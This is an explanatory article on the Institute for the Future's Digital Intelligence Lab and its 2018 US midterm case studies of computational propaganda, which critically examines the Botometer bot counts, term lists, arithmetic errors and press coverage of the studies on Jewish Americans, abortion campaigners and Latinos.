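# Samuel Woolley's Digital Intelligence Lab and its studies of computational propaganda in the 2018 US midterms

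## What was the Digital Intelligence Lab, and what did its midterm series set out to learn?

The Digital Intelligence Lab was a small social science research group at the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a non-profit think tank in Palo Alto, California. Samuel Woolley, a communication scholar, founded it in autumn 2017 and ran it until 2019. The lab studied computational propaganda, the use of algorithms, automation and human curation on social media to manipulate public opinion. Its main work on the United States was *The Human Consequences of Computational Propaganda*, a series of eight case studies that IFTF published together in May 2019. The studies examine online attacks on particular social and political groups in the months before the November 2018 midterm elections, held halfway through Donald Trump's first term.

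### From Oxford to Palo Alto

Woolley began studying political bots in 2013, as a doctoral student at the University of Washington. He told the PBS documentary programme FRONTLINE, in *Sam Woolley* (2018), that he had worked on a Barack Obama campaign and had noticed how many suspect accounts were posting about politics on social media. He and his adviser, Philip Howard, came up with the phrase "computational propaganda" for a research grant. They took the work to the University of Oxford, where Woolley was research director of the Computational Propaganda Project from 2015 to 2017.

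The midterm series took much of its plan from the Oxford project's large comparative study. Woolley and Howard (2017), in *Computational Propaganda Worldwide*, summarised case studies of nine countries, for which 12 researchers interviewed 65 experts and analysed tens of millions of posts. Each country's authors knew its language and politics, and all of them started from the same basic questions. The lab did something close to this in 2018, with American social groups in place of countries.

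IFTF introduced Woolley as its "newest Research Director", in charge of a "newly formed" lab, in an October 2017 notice for a public talk, *Bots, Disinformation, Computational Propaganda* (2017). Later publications call him the lab's director, and by 2019 Katie Joseff, his co-author on the midterm work, held the title of research director. Woolley's *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a lab budget of $700,000 a year, from the Ford, Hewlett and Open Society foundations, and a team of ten fellows, researchers and staff. In 2018 and 2019 he was also a fellow at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. He left the lab in 2019 for the University of Texas at Austin.

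The lab was interested in the potential benefits of bots as well as their harms. According to the Institute for the Future's *Digital Intelligence Lab Research Archive*, the questions that guided its research included whether bots could serve as "digital scaffolding" for activists, journalists and teachers, and whether similar tools could give early warning of a harassment campaign.

### Bots, trolls and the score between them

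In this literature, a bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or in part, and a political bot is one used for political communication. Many bots do routine, legitimate work such as posting headlines. Trolling is posting to provoke, intimidate or exhaust a target, and people do it alone or in organised groups. Doxxing is publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them. In a passage that The Jerusalem Post quoted in *Jewish Americans likely to be targeted ahead of U.S. elections*, Woolley and Joseff warned that doxxing can bring large amounts of abuse to the victim's phone and email and lead to stalking in person.

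Woolley's definition of computational propaganda changed slightly between publications. The Oxford version includes "human curation", while the one he gave in 2018 mentions only automation and algorithms. The 2018 wording would hardly cover a mob of people typing harassment by hand, but in practice the lab always counted them. The first midterm study, which the ADL published, reported that hidden human users often delivered the worst antisemitic attacks.

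The researchers relied on Botometer, a machine-learning tool from Indiana University, to find bots. Botometer converts an account's public data into numerical features, such as the account's age, its balance of followers to accounts followed, the rhythm of its posting, and the variety of its wording. A classifier trained on accounts that people had labeled as human or automated then gives the account a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the account resembles the bots in the training data, but does not prove that software runs it. To report what share of accounts were bots, researchers therefore have to choose a threshold, and the studies in this series used 0.5 or 0.6. A lower threshold catches more bots but also mislabels more humans who post a great deal. At Oxford, Woolley and Howard had already found that some quite active bot networks fell below their formal cut-off, and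 other researchers have since disputed Botometer's accuracy.

### Governments that troll, and journalists who are fooled

In July 2018, before the midterm series, the lab published *State-Sponsored Trolling* (Nyst and Monaco, 2018), a report on campaigns against critics of the state in Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ecuador, the Philippines, Turkey, Venezuela and the United States. Carly Nyst, a human rights lawyer, and Nick Monaco, a research affiliate of the lab, wrote the report, and Woolley edited it. Much of the research predated the lab. It began in late 2015 as a joint effort under Camille François, with help from the International Press Institute and the citizen-journalism network Global Voices.

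Their opening case is Martha Roldós, an investigative journalist in Ecuador. In January 2014 a state newspaper printed her private emails with an American foundation and claimed that she was in effect a CIA agent. A wave of abusive messages and doctored images followed, and the president, Rafael Correa, repeated the newspaper's claims on television. Nobody can easily establish who sent each message in an attack like this, and Nyst and Monaco thought that policy makers should worry less about who did it than about who was to blame. They distinguished four degrees of state responsibility:

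- The state executes the attack itself, through paid staff or organised volunteers. Their examples include Russia's Internet Research Agency.
- The state directs or coordinates other people. Venezuela's communications ministry used channels on the messaging app Telegram to pass hashtags and memes to supporters.
- The state incites an attack, when leaders or friendly media point out a target and leave the rest to their followers.
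- The state leverages or endorses an attack that it did not visibly start. Rodrigo Duterte, the president of the Philippines, gave press accreditation to bloggers who took part in harassment campaigns.

The lower categories of the scheme are vaguer. As an example of incitement, Nyst and Monaco cite the American commentator Erick Erickson, whom trolls attacked after Trump insulted him on Twitter and the news site Breitbart ran an article about him. But their source is a press account from 2016, when Trump was a candidate and held no office, so it is hard to see which state was responsible. Their data are also uneven, because many of the attacks were over before anyone thought to collect the messages. They could measure the scale of some attacks, such as a three-day campaign in which 5,800 Twitter accounts sent 13,723 tweets against the Turkish journalist Ceyda Karan.

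The lab's other large study, *Journalism and False Information* by Carter Persen, Joseff and colleagues, combined a survey with interviews to find out how false information was affecting news work. The survey covered 1,018 journalists at regional and national publications in the United States. More than 80 per cent admitted to having fallen for false information online, and only 14.9 per cent had received training in how to report on it, according to *Study: Journalists need help covering misinformation*, a summary by the newspaper trade association SNPA. The first figure is less damning than it looks, because it may include journalists who were fooled only once or who caught the mistake before printing anything. The training figure is more useful because newsrooms can provide more training.

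Carter Persen and colleagues also ran an experiment on labelling news stories. People in a network improved their judgements more when they rated a story's credibility on a continuous scale than when they could only mark it true or false. In poorly informed networks, the true-or-false labels could spread error.

### What Woolley said about automation and AI

In these years Woolley talked about bots mainly as a matter of scale. Even a crude bot could be useful to a propagandist if it let one person post as much as thousands of people would. He explained the mechanics in *The Rise of Computational Propaganda*, a 2017 interview with Frauenfelder for IFTF. A simple bot posts phrases its programmer has written and attaches a link to an article. Other bots only retweet what their buyer wants retweeted. If a network of bots promotes a hashtag heavily enough, a platform's ranking software may count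 the traffic as real interest and show the topic to ordinary users. Woolley called the resulting illusion of popularity "manufactured consensus".

Bots can attract real followers who remain after the bots disappear. Gilad Lotan, a former colleague of Woolley's, once bought a cheap Twitter following as an experiment. Most of the fake accounts eventually disappeared, but by then many real people had followed him too, leaving him with a larger audience than he started with.

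By March 2018, when he spoke to FRONTLINE, Woolley was placing more emphasis on suppression. Bots could flood a hashtag with junk so that activists could no longer use it to organise. He had talked to journalists in Mexico who stopped posting after such attacks, and to some who left the country. He called this a chilling effect, meaning that people withdraw from public speech or politics for fear of attack, and it became one of the main things researchers looked for in the midterm series. He also told FRONTLINE that the problem went beyond bots to include "human armies" and individual users who had learned to game a platform.

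Two other remarks in that interview bear on the lab's figures. Social media companies had criticized his team's early methods for identifying bots, and Woolley admitted that some of the criticism was probably correct. He also described himself as a qualitative researcher and said, "I don't crunch numbers." His strength was in long conversations with people who built bots, and later with people whom bots and trolls attacked.

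AI in the narrower sense, meaning software that learns, comes up mostly in Woolley's later writing. In a 2020 chapter, *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, he noted that machine learning was helping social bots learn from their surroundings. He thought even the most sophisticated bots still struggled with emotion, humour and sarcasm, which made them easier to spot than hybrid accounts run jointly by a person and a program. That was a fair description in 2020, but chatbots built on large language models have since made it obsolete. He wanted better software for investigators, including tools that used machine learning, but thought software could deal with only part of the problem.

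According to the same chapter, researchers had repeatedly shown that bots were active in political discussion, but there was little evidence that bots had large effects offline, and few studies had connected them to the outcome of an election.

### The design of the midterm series

In *It's Time to Examine How Online Disinformation Affects Social Groups*, published on the ADL's website in July 2018, Woolley (2018) called for research on the "human element". He argued that researchers had concentrated on national elections and security crises. They had combined large data sets with fieldwork among the people who make or track propaganda tools, he wrote, but had given too little attention to the people exposed to propaganda.

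In the same short essay, he also wrote that marginalised social and issue groups "have been the primary targets" of online propaganda in the United States. He cited Russian Facebook pages that posed as Black Lives Matter groups, and automated accounts that stirred up anger against a Latino advocacy group during the 2017 race for governor of Virginia. He wrote this three months before the first of the midterm studies came out. *The Human Consequences of Computational Propaganda*, the Institute for the Future's web page for the finished series, later presented as a finding what Woolley had believed at the outset, that these groups were targeted at a disproportionately high level.

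The lab commissioned the studies from academics and think-tank researchers, as BuzzFeed News reported in *Vulnerable Groups Could Be Targeted And Silenced Online Ahead Of 2020 Election*. The eight subjects were Jewish Americans, Muslim Americans, Latino Americans, moderate Republicans, Black women who own guns, immigration activists, environmental activists, and campaigners on both sides of the abortion question, who shared one study. The number varies in the lab's own records. IFTF's page for the series lists seven, omitting Jewish Americans, and Woolley's curriculum vitae gives the number as nine. Some of the groups share a religion or an ancestry, others share only a cause, and the abortion study covers two camps that were attacking each other.

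Where possible, the lab found authors who belonged to the group being studied. Joseff and Woolley (2019) wrote in *The Human Consequences of Computational Propaganda*, the executive summary of the series, that the lab did this deliberately to widen the circle of people who speak about the subject. An insider is also more likely to recognise a coded insult, and people who have been harassed may talk more freely to someone from their own community. But an author may share the group's view of its opponents, so it is more important that readers can check how the author chose the interviewees and search terms.

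Most of the teams gathered tweets by hashtag, millions across the series, and ran the accounts through Botometer to estimate how much of the conversation came from bots. They also interviewed members of the group they were studying about what had happened to them and what they did afterwards. The counts were meant to show the size of the problem, and the interviews the harm it did. Woolley held that measuring the volume of disinformation mattered, but that nobody could understand its effect on democracy without looking at the harm to particular groups.

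This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves gaps. The tweets show what circulated, not who read it or stopped posting because of it. Interviewees can describe fear and withdrawal first-hand, but they were few and the researchers picked them for their experience, so their accounts cannot establish how common it was. The claim of disproportionate targeting also needs a comparison with people outside the groups studied, and none of the eight subjects is an ordinary cross-section of users who could serve as a baseline.

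The lab's choice of platforms depended on what data was available. Woolley had told FRONTLINE that his earlier research relied on Twitter because Twitter shared data and Facebook did not. Most of the midterm studies also relied on Twitter, although the Latino study used Reddit. As a result, the studies often measured activity on a different platform from the one where interviewees reported the harm. The Jewish Americans in the series, for example, said that their worst harassment came on Facebook. Some of the quantitative work was also preliminary. In *Women's Reproductive Rights*, Nonnecke (2019) called the abortion study's findings "initial" and left a detailed analysis of how bots and other accounts influenced each other to a later stage.

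The study of Jewish Americans, by Woolley and Joseff, came out first, on 26 October 2018, less than two weeks before the vote. The next day a gunman who had posted antisemitic messages for months on Gab, a social media site friendly to extremists, killed eleven people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh, as Woolley (2019) recounted in *Computational Propaganda and the Democratic Process*. The complete series followed in May 2019, six months after the elections, and by then Woolley and Joseff were presenting it as a warning about 2020.

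## What did the study of Jewish Americans measure and find?

*Computational Propaganda, Jewish-Americans and the 2018 Midterms* (Woolley and Joseff, 2018) was the first and best-known study of the series. Woolley and Joseff interviewed five Jewish Americans in public life and counted hostile words in 7.5 million tweets. They concluded that bots amplified antisemitic abuse but that people were responsible for most of it, and for the worst of it. The interviews support this conclusion, but the count is much weaker evidence because several of the published figures contradict one another and many of the words they counted had nothing to do with Jews.

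Woolley wrote the study during his ADL fellowship, one of the first three funded by the Belfer family's foundation. The ADL, which published the study, has an obvious interest in one that finds a lot of antisemitism. But Woolley and Joseff published their hashtags, search terms and totals, so anyone can redo most of the calculations.

### The interviews

The five interviewees, identified by pseudonyms, included a former political candidate, a candidate about to take office, an economist and journalists. All reported online attacks in 2018. Three had been doxxed, each time after a news article appeared.

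For the two politicians, the article was a friendly profile by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service. They suspected that antisemitic groups were reading the agency's stories to pick targets. "Angie" had been getting hate messages for some time before she learned that David Duke, a white supremacist leader, had shared her profile. "Ellen" woke up to thousands of messages by email, voicemail, Facebook and Instagram, some of them threatening sexual violence, after the founder of a neo-Nazi website told his supporters to attack her. The FBI got involved, and police patrolled the area around her house. She was still receiving threats nearly two years later, so the most serious attack in the study began around the 2016 election, well before the midterms.

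The third victim was a journalist who had interviewed someone at a white nationalist rally. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, published his details and then filled his online wedding guestbook with threats and references to the Holocaust.

The interviewees knew about bots but were more worried about people, who had attacked them more often. The economist, "Mark", noticed that many of his attackers used the same messages and tactics as automated propaganda. On closer inspection, they turned out to be real people who seemed to be working in groups.

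All five found Twitter worse than Facebook. They could keep strangers off a private Facebook page, but anyone on Twitter could mention them in a post, and the site would notify them even if the post was abusive. One man who lived in the United States changed the location in his profile to Germany, and the harassment stopped. He guessed that Germany's stricter rules had led Twitter to hide either the abuse from him or his tweets from the abusers.

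Woolley and Joseff inferred from these conversations that antisemitic harassment has a chilling effect on Jewish Americans' participation in public life. Five people is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, and their responses to the harassment differed. Some said that the threats made them speak out more. Others made adjustments, often because they feared for relatives and partners. All five felt that their work required them to stay on Twitter.

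Prominent people may also receive far more antisemitic abuse than everyone else. Woolley and Joseff cite an earlier ADL study of 800 journalists, who received 19,253 openly antisemitic tweets in a year. Ten of them received 83 per cent of the tweets, or about 1,600 each, while the other 790 received about four each.

### How the tweets were counted

The quantitative half of the study had four steps:

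1. Woolley and Joseff chose 233 political hashtags and sorted them into 94 conservative, 106 liberal, 20 extremist and 13 neutral ones. They collected 7,512,594 tweets that used them, in batches, between 31 August and 17 September 2018.
2. They searched the text of the tweets for a list of terms related to Jews or antisemitism, ignoring any that appeared in hashtags, usernames or links.
3. They graded each term as derogatory, lean derogatory, context dependent, lean context dependent, neutral or "other". The last group held words that Jews have used disparagingly about outsiders or each other.
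4. They took the accounts that had used derogatory or lean derogatory terms at least five times and ran them through Botometer, the bot-detection tool, with a bot threshold of 0.5.

This procedure measures how often certain words came up in political talk on Twitter, so it would have missed most of what the interviewees described. The sample excluded voicemails and any threat sent to a journalist without a political hashtag. A photograph of someone's face edited into a gas chamber contains no words to search for. Woolley and Joseff also describe a code in which antisemites put three sets of brackets around a Jewish name, but their published term list includes only the word "echoes", after the code's nickname, and not the brackets themselves.

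### Bots and humans

Botometer returned scores for 3,060 of the 3,733 accounts that reached five uses, rating 861 as likely bots and 2,199 as likely human. The last two rows of this table were recalculated from the published totals and rates.

| | Likely bots | Likely human |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 861 (28.1%) | 2,199 (71.9%) |
| All tweets by these accounts | 426,023 (43.1%) | 561,433 (56.9%) |
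| Share of those tweets with a derogatory or lean derogatory term | 2.52% | 4.05% |
| Tweets with such a term (recount) | about 10,700 (32%) | about 22,700 (68%) |
| Such tweets per account (recount) | 12.5 | 10.3 |

The ADL's PDF gives the human share of accounts as 67.45 per cent, but that and the bots' 28.14 per cent do not add up to 100. The human figure comes from dividing 2,199 by 3,260 instead of 3,060, probably because somebody mistyped a digit. Woolley and Joseff also put the number of accounts without a score at 727, but 3,733 minus 3,060 is 673.

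The missing accounts matter more than the typing errors because they are 18 per cent of the total. Woolley and Joseff speculated that Twitter might have removed them. The bot share would be 23 per cent if none of them were bots and 41 per cent if all of them were. Elsewhere in the text the share is "as many as 30 percent" and then between 30 and 40 per cent. The 30 to 40 per cent range could be right only if many of the missing accounts were bots, and nobody knows whether they were.

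The 43 per cent figure is the bots' share of everything these accounts tweeted, on any subject. The ADL, in a press release headed *In Runup to the Midterms, Study Finds Marked Rise in Far-Right's Use* (2018), cited it as evidence that bots made more derogatory comments about Jews, on average, than humans did. Bots did post about a fifth more of these comments per account, but they also tweeted nearly twice as much per account, so a smaller share of their tweets was derogatory.

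That recount depends on the derogatory column of a table that has errors in the PDF, which repeats the same figure for derogatory, context-dependent and neutral terms (2.52 per cent for bots and 4.05 for humans). The web edition by Woolley and Joseff fixes most of this. It still gives 4.05 for humans' use of neutral terms, where the row's total implies about 0.35, but both editions agree on the derogatory column. The text still says that humans were more likely to use every category of term, but the corrected table shows that bots used context-dependent terms slightly more, in 2.82 per cent of their tweets against 2.41 for humans.

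Even with the arithmetic corrected, the bot share is hard to interpret. Woolley and Joseff did not run Botometer on accounts that used no derogatory terms, so the study can't show whether bots were more common among the abusive accounts than among accounts tweeting about politics in general. The cut-off of five uses also favours accounts that tweet a lot, as bots tend to do.

### What the term list caught

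The derogatory and lean derogatory terms appear about 65,500 times in the sample, fewer than one use for every hundred tweets. The abbreviation "nwo" accounts for 27,318 of those uses, or 42 per cent, while the best-known English slur for Jews appears 168 times. "Nwo" stands for New World Order, a conspiracy theory about an elite that plans to bring the world under totalitarian rule. In many versions the elite is Jewish, and Woolley and Joseff trace the idea to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery from Russia. That is a fair reason to call the term "lean derogatory", but some believers in the theory never mention Jews, and the count does not separate their uses of the term from antisemitic ones.

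Other terms are even less reliable signs of antisemitism. "Soap", which was counted 4,656 times, is on the list because extremists use it in jokes about the Holocaust. When Woolley and Joseff looked at the tweets under one anti-Trump hashtag, they found that people often used the word to compare Trump's presidency to a soap opera. They reported this but left the word in the count. "Aryan", with 3,796 uses, is graded as fully derogatory, yet under a hashtag for Democrats most accounts were using it to accuse Trump and other Republicans of racism.

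The list could also miss antisemitic accounts. Its most frequent term, with 36,916 uses, was the surname of George Soros, the Jewish financier and Democratic donor whom conspiracy theorists routinely cast as a puppet master. Woolley and Joseff graded his name as context dependent, which is reasonable, since people also mention him in ordinary political argument. But this meant an account could accuse Soros every day of running the world and never qualify for the bot test, while another could qualify with five tweets about soap operas. The count of 861 therefore covers bots that repeatedly used words on the list, and it is unknown how many of them were attacking Jews.

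Words that extremists had taken from Jewish speech hardly appear in the 2018 sample, where "shoah" occurs 30 times and "goyim" 67. Woolley and Joseff describe this co-opting in some detail, including mock-Yiddish phrases that make fun of the Holocaust. Kerstein (2019), in *New Study Finds There May Be 'Coordinated Vilification' Campaign Against Jewish Americans*, quotes the finished series as presenting the co-opting of "shoah" and "goyim" as a finding about Jewish Americans. The practice is real, but people evidently did little of it under mainstream political hashtags.

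### The hashtag table

Woolley and Joseff made another error in comparing left and right. They wrote that conservative hashtags drew six times as many tweets as liberal ones, but their breakdown a few paragraphs later is 58.09 per cent conservative, 31.01 per cent liberal, 9.51 per cent neutral and 0.88 per cent extremist. By those figures, conservative hashtags drew 1.9 times as many tweets as liberal ones.

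The "six times" figure comes from a table that lists 4,802,207 conservative tweets, 786,225 liberal and 2,563,308 neutral. The liberal and neutral counts look swapped, because the larger one matches the 31.01 per cent that the text assigns to liberal hashtags, and the smaller one matches the 9.51 per cent it assigns to neutral hashtags. The four most popular liberal hashtags also add up to 1.48 million tweets, nearly twice the printed liberal total. This is weaker evidence of a swap, since a tweet with two hashtags counts twice, and the six most popular conservative hashtags also exceed their own total by a quarter.

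The table gives derogatory or lean derogatory terms in 0.82 per cent of conservative tweets, 0.53 per cent of liberal, 2.02 per cent of neutral and 2.51 per cent of extremist ones. If the swap affected only the totals, these rates still hold, and liberal tweets had the lowest. If it affected the labels of whole rows, the liberal rate is 2.02 per cent, about two and a half times the conservative rate.

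The number of term uses favours the explanation that only the totals were swapped. In that case, the table implies about 70,700 derogatory tweets, close to the 65,500 uses on the term list. If whole rows were swapped, it implies about 97,100, which is far too many. So the liberal rate was probably the low one. Even if it was, the conservative rate was close to the average for the whole sample, and the term list is too crude for ranking political camps.

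The hashtag counts are more informative about QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump is secretly fighting a global ring of child abusers. QAnon was less than a year old, but its name was the second most popular hashtag in the sample, with 989,277 tweets, and its main slogan was third, with 745,311. Woolley and Joseff called this surprising and pointed out the theory's antisemitic undertones, with Soros and the Rothschild family as puppeteers. Their search list included about a dozen QAnon hashtags, so the sample exaggerates QAnon's share of political Twitter, but the raw numbers were large for such a new theory.

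### From the report to the headlines

The report came out the day before the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting, in the same week that somebody sent Soros a pipe bomb. Many readers first heard of the report in coverage of the shooting, which often stated its findings more strongly than Woolley and Joseff had.

Some of the exaggeration began with the ADL's press release, which put 80.26 per cent of "the harassing tweets" under right-wing hashtags. In the report, that figure is the conservative share of all tweets with the ten most popular hashtags, whatever their subject. By the table's rates, the conservative share of derogatory tweets would be between 41 and 56 per cent, depending on how the swap happened. The press release also described Soros as "invoked by far the most in harassing tweets". His name came first on the term list, but "Nazi" was not far behind with 31,735 uses, and the study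 had not classed tweets about him as harassing.

Woolley and Joseff had written that members of the Jewish community described a marked rise in attacks, but the press release presented the rise as a finding of the study. An ABC News story, *Day before Pittsburgh synagogue attack, new study showed a spike in online* (Francescani, 2018), then used the word "spike" in its headline. Tweets from 18 days cannot show a rise, because there is no earlier period to compare them with. The interviewees may well have been right, but their accounts were the only new evidence of a rise.

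The bot figure also changed in news coverage. WHYY, a Philadelphia station, ran an NPR story on its website under the headline *Nearly 30 percent of anti-Semitic online attacks are bots*, although the story's first sentence correctly referred to accounts. The headline's figure happens to be close to the recount's 32 per cent of derogatory tweets, but neither number is a share of attacks. The Associated Press story *Study: Online attacks on US Jews ramp up before Election Day* (2018) referred to accounts throughout.

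Reporters wanted to know who was behind the bots, but the study had not tried to find out, so Joseff and Woolley could only guess. Joseff told NPR that neo-Nazis could easily have bought them, since even high-school students knew how to buy fake accounts. Woolley raised the possibility that Russia was posing as American white nationalists.

Woolley also overstated the study's findings after the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting. In a later post for the ADL, he wrote that he and Joseff had pointed to a correlation between online threats and offline violence against Jews. They had not measured a correlation, but had cited other people's figures for both, including a 57 per cent increase in antisemitic incidents in 2017, and suggested that the online harassment "arguably fomented" the offline kind.

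### The 2019 edition

The ADL's three editions each correct different mistakes. The web page has the right human share, 71.86 per cent, and drops two terms from the list, which raises the share of "nwo" to 47 per cent. But the web page and one PDF name the wrong neo-Nazi as the man who set his followers on Ellen. The other PDF correctly names Don Black but has the wrong human share. None of the three corrects the "six times" claim.

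The Social Science Research Council's catalogue lists the version in IFTF's finished series as Joseff and Woolley (2019). The entry has the old title and an abstract from the 2018 text, but the report itself had changed considerably. It drew on 17 interviews instead of five, according to The Forward's *Online Harassment Of Jews Is Getting Worse*. The press coverage focused on those interviews and on Soros, and did not indicate whether anyone had corrected the tables.

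The new edition treated some ambiguous words differently. The researchers now judged more than 85 per cent of the tweets that mentioned Soros to be antisemitic. If that share held for the 2018 count, it would add about 31,000 tweets to the 65,500 derogatory uses, so leaving him out had been a serious omission. People rarely used "neo-Nazi" or "Hitler" against Jews, and mostly used them to criticise or defend Trump. "Nazi" appeared in 72 per cent of tweets about the Proud Boys, a far-right group, most likely because critics were calling the group Nazis. In 2018 Woolley and Joseff had thought such innocent uses of the word unlikely under extremist hashtags.

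The biggest addition was harassment of Jews by other Jews over Israel. The 2018 introduction included a plan to discuss attacks "against and within the community", but the text covered only attacks from outside, mostly by the far right. The Forward reported that some of the worst harassment described in the 2019 interviews came from fellow Jews. Supporters of Israel, anti-Zionists, and progressives who backed a Jewish state but opposed many of its policies all described "Twitter mobs" and organised misinformation aimed at people like themselves. One interviewee quoted by BuzzFeed News blamed "coordinated misinformation campaigns conducted by Jewish organizations".

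People with opposing views all reported this, so it is unlikely to be just one faction's grievance. But each camp was describing its opponents, and the published accounts contain no analysis of the tweets that could show whether anyone coordinated the attacks. The term list would not have helped with such an analysis, because an argument between Jews about Israel need not contain antisemitic language.

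The two editions also differ on platforms. The five people interviewed for the 2018 edition found Twitter worse, but Facebook was the worst in the 2019 edition, according to The Jerusalem Post. The larger group of interviewees in 2019 may explain the difference, since quarrels within a community could easily take place on Facebook, among people who already know each other. One of the accounts may also be mistaken.

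## What did the other seven case studies find?

Researchers on the other seven studies found many of the tactics that Jewish Americans had reported, but some of their main claims rest on a handful of accounts, most clearly in the abortion and Latino studies. Both of those teams worked only from posts and interviewed nobody. Details of the other five studies come second-hand, mostly from BuzzFeed News.

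### Bots in the abortion debate

Nonnecke and four co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1.7 million tweets from 463,261 accounts between 27 August and 7 September 2018. The Senate hearing on Brett Kavanaugh, Trump's nominee to the Supreme Court, began during this period. Many people thought he would vote to overturn the constitutional right to abortion. The collection ended before the accusations of sexual assault against Kavanaugh became public, so the tweets don't cover the fiercest part of the fight over his nomination.

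The team mapped which accounts mentioned which others and measured each account's betweenness centrality, meaning how often it lies on the shortest chain of mentions between two other accounts. High-scoring accounts connect parts of a conversation that might otherwise have little contact. The team ran the 836 most central accounts through Botometer and classed 137 (16 per cent) as bots, using a threshold of 0.6. Sixteen trained coders then read all 872 tweets from the ten most central bots, five on each side of the abortion question, and marked which were harassing and which were politically divisive.

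Nonnecke concluded that bots on both sides were "highly centralized" in the network. This is circular, because the team ran Botometer only on accounts it had already picked for their centrality. The study therefore can't show whether bots were more central than people. Six of the 20 most central accounts were bots, and the highest-ranked bot was sixth.

The team's other main conclusion was that anti-abortion bots were more likely to harass and abortion-rights bots were more likely to be divisive. The table shows totals of the published figures for the ten accounts.

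| | Anti-abortion bots | Abortion-rights bots |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5 | 5 |
| Tweets | 145 | 727 |
| Harassing tweets | 55 (38%) | 48 (7%) |
| Politically divisive tweets | 39 (27%) | 142 (20%) |

The conclusion about harassment is well supported for these ten accounts. Every anti-abortion account had a higher rate of harassing tweets than every abortion-rights account. Two anti-abortion accounts sent 44 of that side's 55 harassing tweets, but the rate for the other three was still 17 per cent.

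The conclusion about divisiveness is true only of the totals. Abortion-rights bots sent more divisive tweets because they sent five times as many tweets overall, but a larger share of the anti-abortion bots' tweets was divisive. Even that difference doesn't mean much, because the rates for individual accounts overlap widely, ranging from 12 to 57 per cent on the anti-abortion side and from 8 to 27 per cent on the abortion-rights side. One abortion-rights account sent 60 of the 142 divisive tweets.

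Ten accounts are too few to represent the bots of two national movements, and their 872 tweets are about one in 2,000 of those collected. It isn't certain that all ten were bots. Nonnecke calls them "confirmed" on the basis of their Botometer scores alone. Over twelve days, one sent just seven tweets on the subject and the busiest sent 262, or about 22 a day, which a keen human could manage.

The categories were also broad. Any offensive, vulgar, aggressive or insulting language counted as harassment, even if the person it described was unlikely to see it. Only one tweet counted as hate speech. Divisive speech included appeals to party loyalty, such as telling Democrats that they must support abortion rights to be true Democrats. The two coders who read each tweet agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement. That is surprisingly high for such subjective judgements,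 and Nonnecke does not explain whether the second coder could see the first one's answers. Some of what the bots did looks like ordinary campaigning. For example, when abortion-rights bots mentioned members of Congress, it was mostly to tell voters how to contact those members about Kavanaugh.

The team also found two false stories about Planned Parenthood, the country's largest abortion provider. In the first, a doctored quotation makes its founder, Margaret Sanger, appear to admit wanting to exterminate black Americans. In the original letter, she worried that such a rumour might spread and suggested that black ministers could help correct it. More than a dozen bots posted the false version, and other accounts retweeted it thousands of times.

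The second story was that Planned Parenthood sells fetal tissue for profit. In 2015 an anti-abortion group, the Center for Medical Progress, promoted it with an undercover video edited to remove statements by Planned Parenthood staff that the organisation made no profit from tissue donation. By 2018 the story had grown to include claims that the tissue went into vaccines and food flavourings. The food claim has a small basis in fact. Companies have tested flavourings on laboratory cells descended from an embryo aborted in the 1970s, but they don't put the cells in food.

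The coders marked tweets for harassment and divisiveness but not for falsehood. The study therefore shows that bots spread these two stories, but not how much of what they posted was false or which side spread more false claims.

### Latinos on Reddit and the data void

Flores-Saviaga and Savage (2019), in *Anti-Latinx Computational Propaganda in the United States*, searched a year of Reddit posts, up to 24 September 2018, for ones that mentioned both Latinos and the midterms. They found 1,463 posts by 968 users, about four a day, in eight subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) devoted to politics and news. The subreddits for Latinos and for Mexico had none. Activity rose and fell with the immigration news, peaking when the Senate debated immigration in February and when the separation of migrant families became a scandal in May and June.

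They interpreted this as a data void, a topic with so little published about it that whoever posts about it dominates what searchers find. As an example, they imagined a voter who reads only Spanish and looks up Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas. If there is little about him in Spanish, someone could publish a false article saying he had paid Latino students' college fees, and the voter would find nothing to contradict it. Flores-Saviaga and Savage argued that pro-Trump trolls were filling such a void on Reddit and that there were almost no neutral sources.

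Their own figures contradict the second half of this argument. They picked out the most active users and sorted them into three types:

- Anti-Trump users were 16 per cent. About a quarter of their posts accused Trump of racism or of cruelty to migrant families.
- Pro-Trump users were 41.5 per cent, and all of them belonged to The_Donald, a subreddit known for trolling. They urged people to vote Republican, posted pictures of Latinos who supported Trump, and sometimes shared crime stories or jokes about illegal immigrants.
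- Neutral users were also 41.5 per cent. They mostly posted news reports, and occasionally debunked false ones.

So neutral users were as common as pro-Trump users among the people who posted most. Flores-Saviaga and Savage also thought the trolls were better at drawing people in, partly through "mega-threads", large discussions set up by a subreddit's moderators. But mega-threads made up 34 per cent of the pro-Trump group's posts and 35 per cent of the neutral group's. The pro-Trump users also invited candidates to answer questions from the public, a method the paper does not attribute to the others.

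Flores-Saviaga and Savage do not state how many people were in the "most active" group. The percentages best fit twelve people, divided into groups of two, five and five. If so, one more person in either of the larger groups would have changed the result.

The first half of the argument, that there was little material, is more plausible. Four posts a day is very few, although the search would have missed posts about immigration or voting that did not name Latinos. But the pair did not check the results of searches in Spanish and English, which they would have needed to do to show that trolls dominated what searchers found. They also used "targeted" to mean "mentioned", so a sympathetic news story about a separated family counted as targeting Latinos.

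Shrestha's (2018) master's thesis, *Midterm 2018 and targeting Latino community through misinformation and disinformation online*, makes the claim about missing voices harder to accept. It used the same Reddit posts along with about 5,900 tweets. Flores-Saviaga and Savage, who thank Shrestha for helping with their study, left out the tweets, although their limitations section still mentions "both social networks". On Twitter, 88.9 per cent of the highly active accounts belonged to pro-Latino organisations such as Voto Latino. The other 11.1 per cent belonged to celebrities who drew huge attention by praising Trump. These percentages are consistent with a total of nine accounts, eight belonging to organisations and one to a celebrity.

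The organisations weren't neutral, since they campaigned to keep DACA, a programme that protects people from deportation if they came to the United States illegally as children. But they weren't extremists, and they encouraged Latinos to register to vote. Because the organisations rarely discussed other political events, Shrestha concluded that nobody in the data was mobilising Latino voters without "extreme behaviors". That seems unfair to groups that were running voter registration drives.

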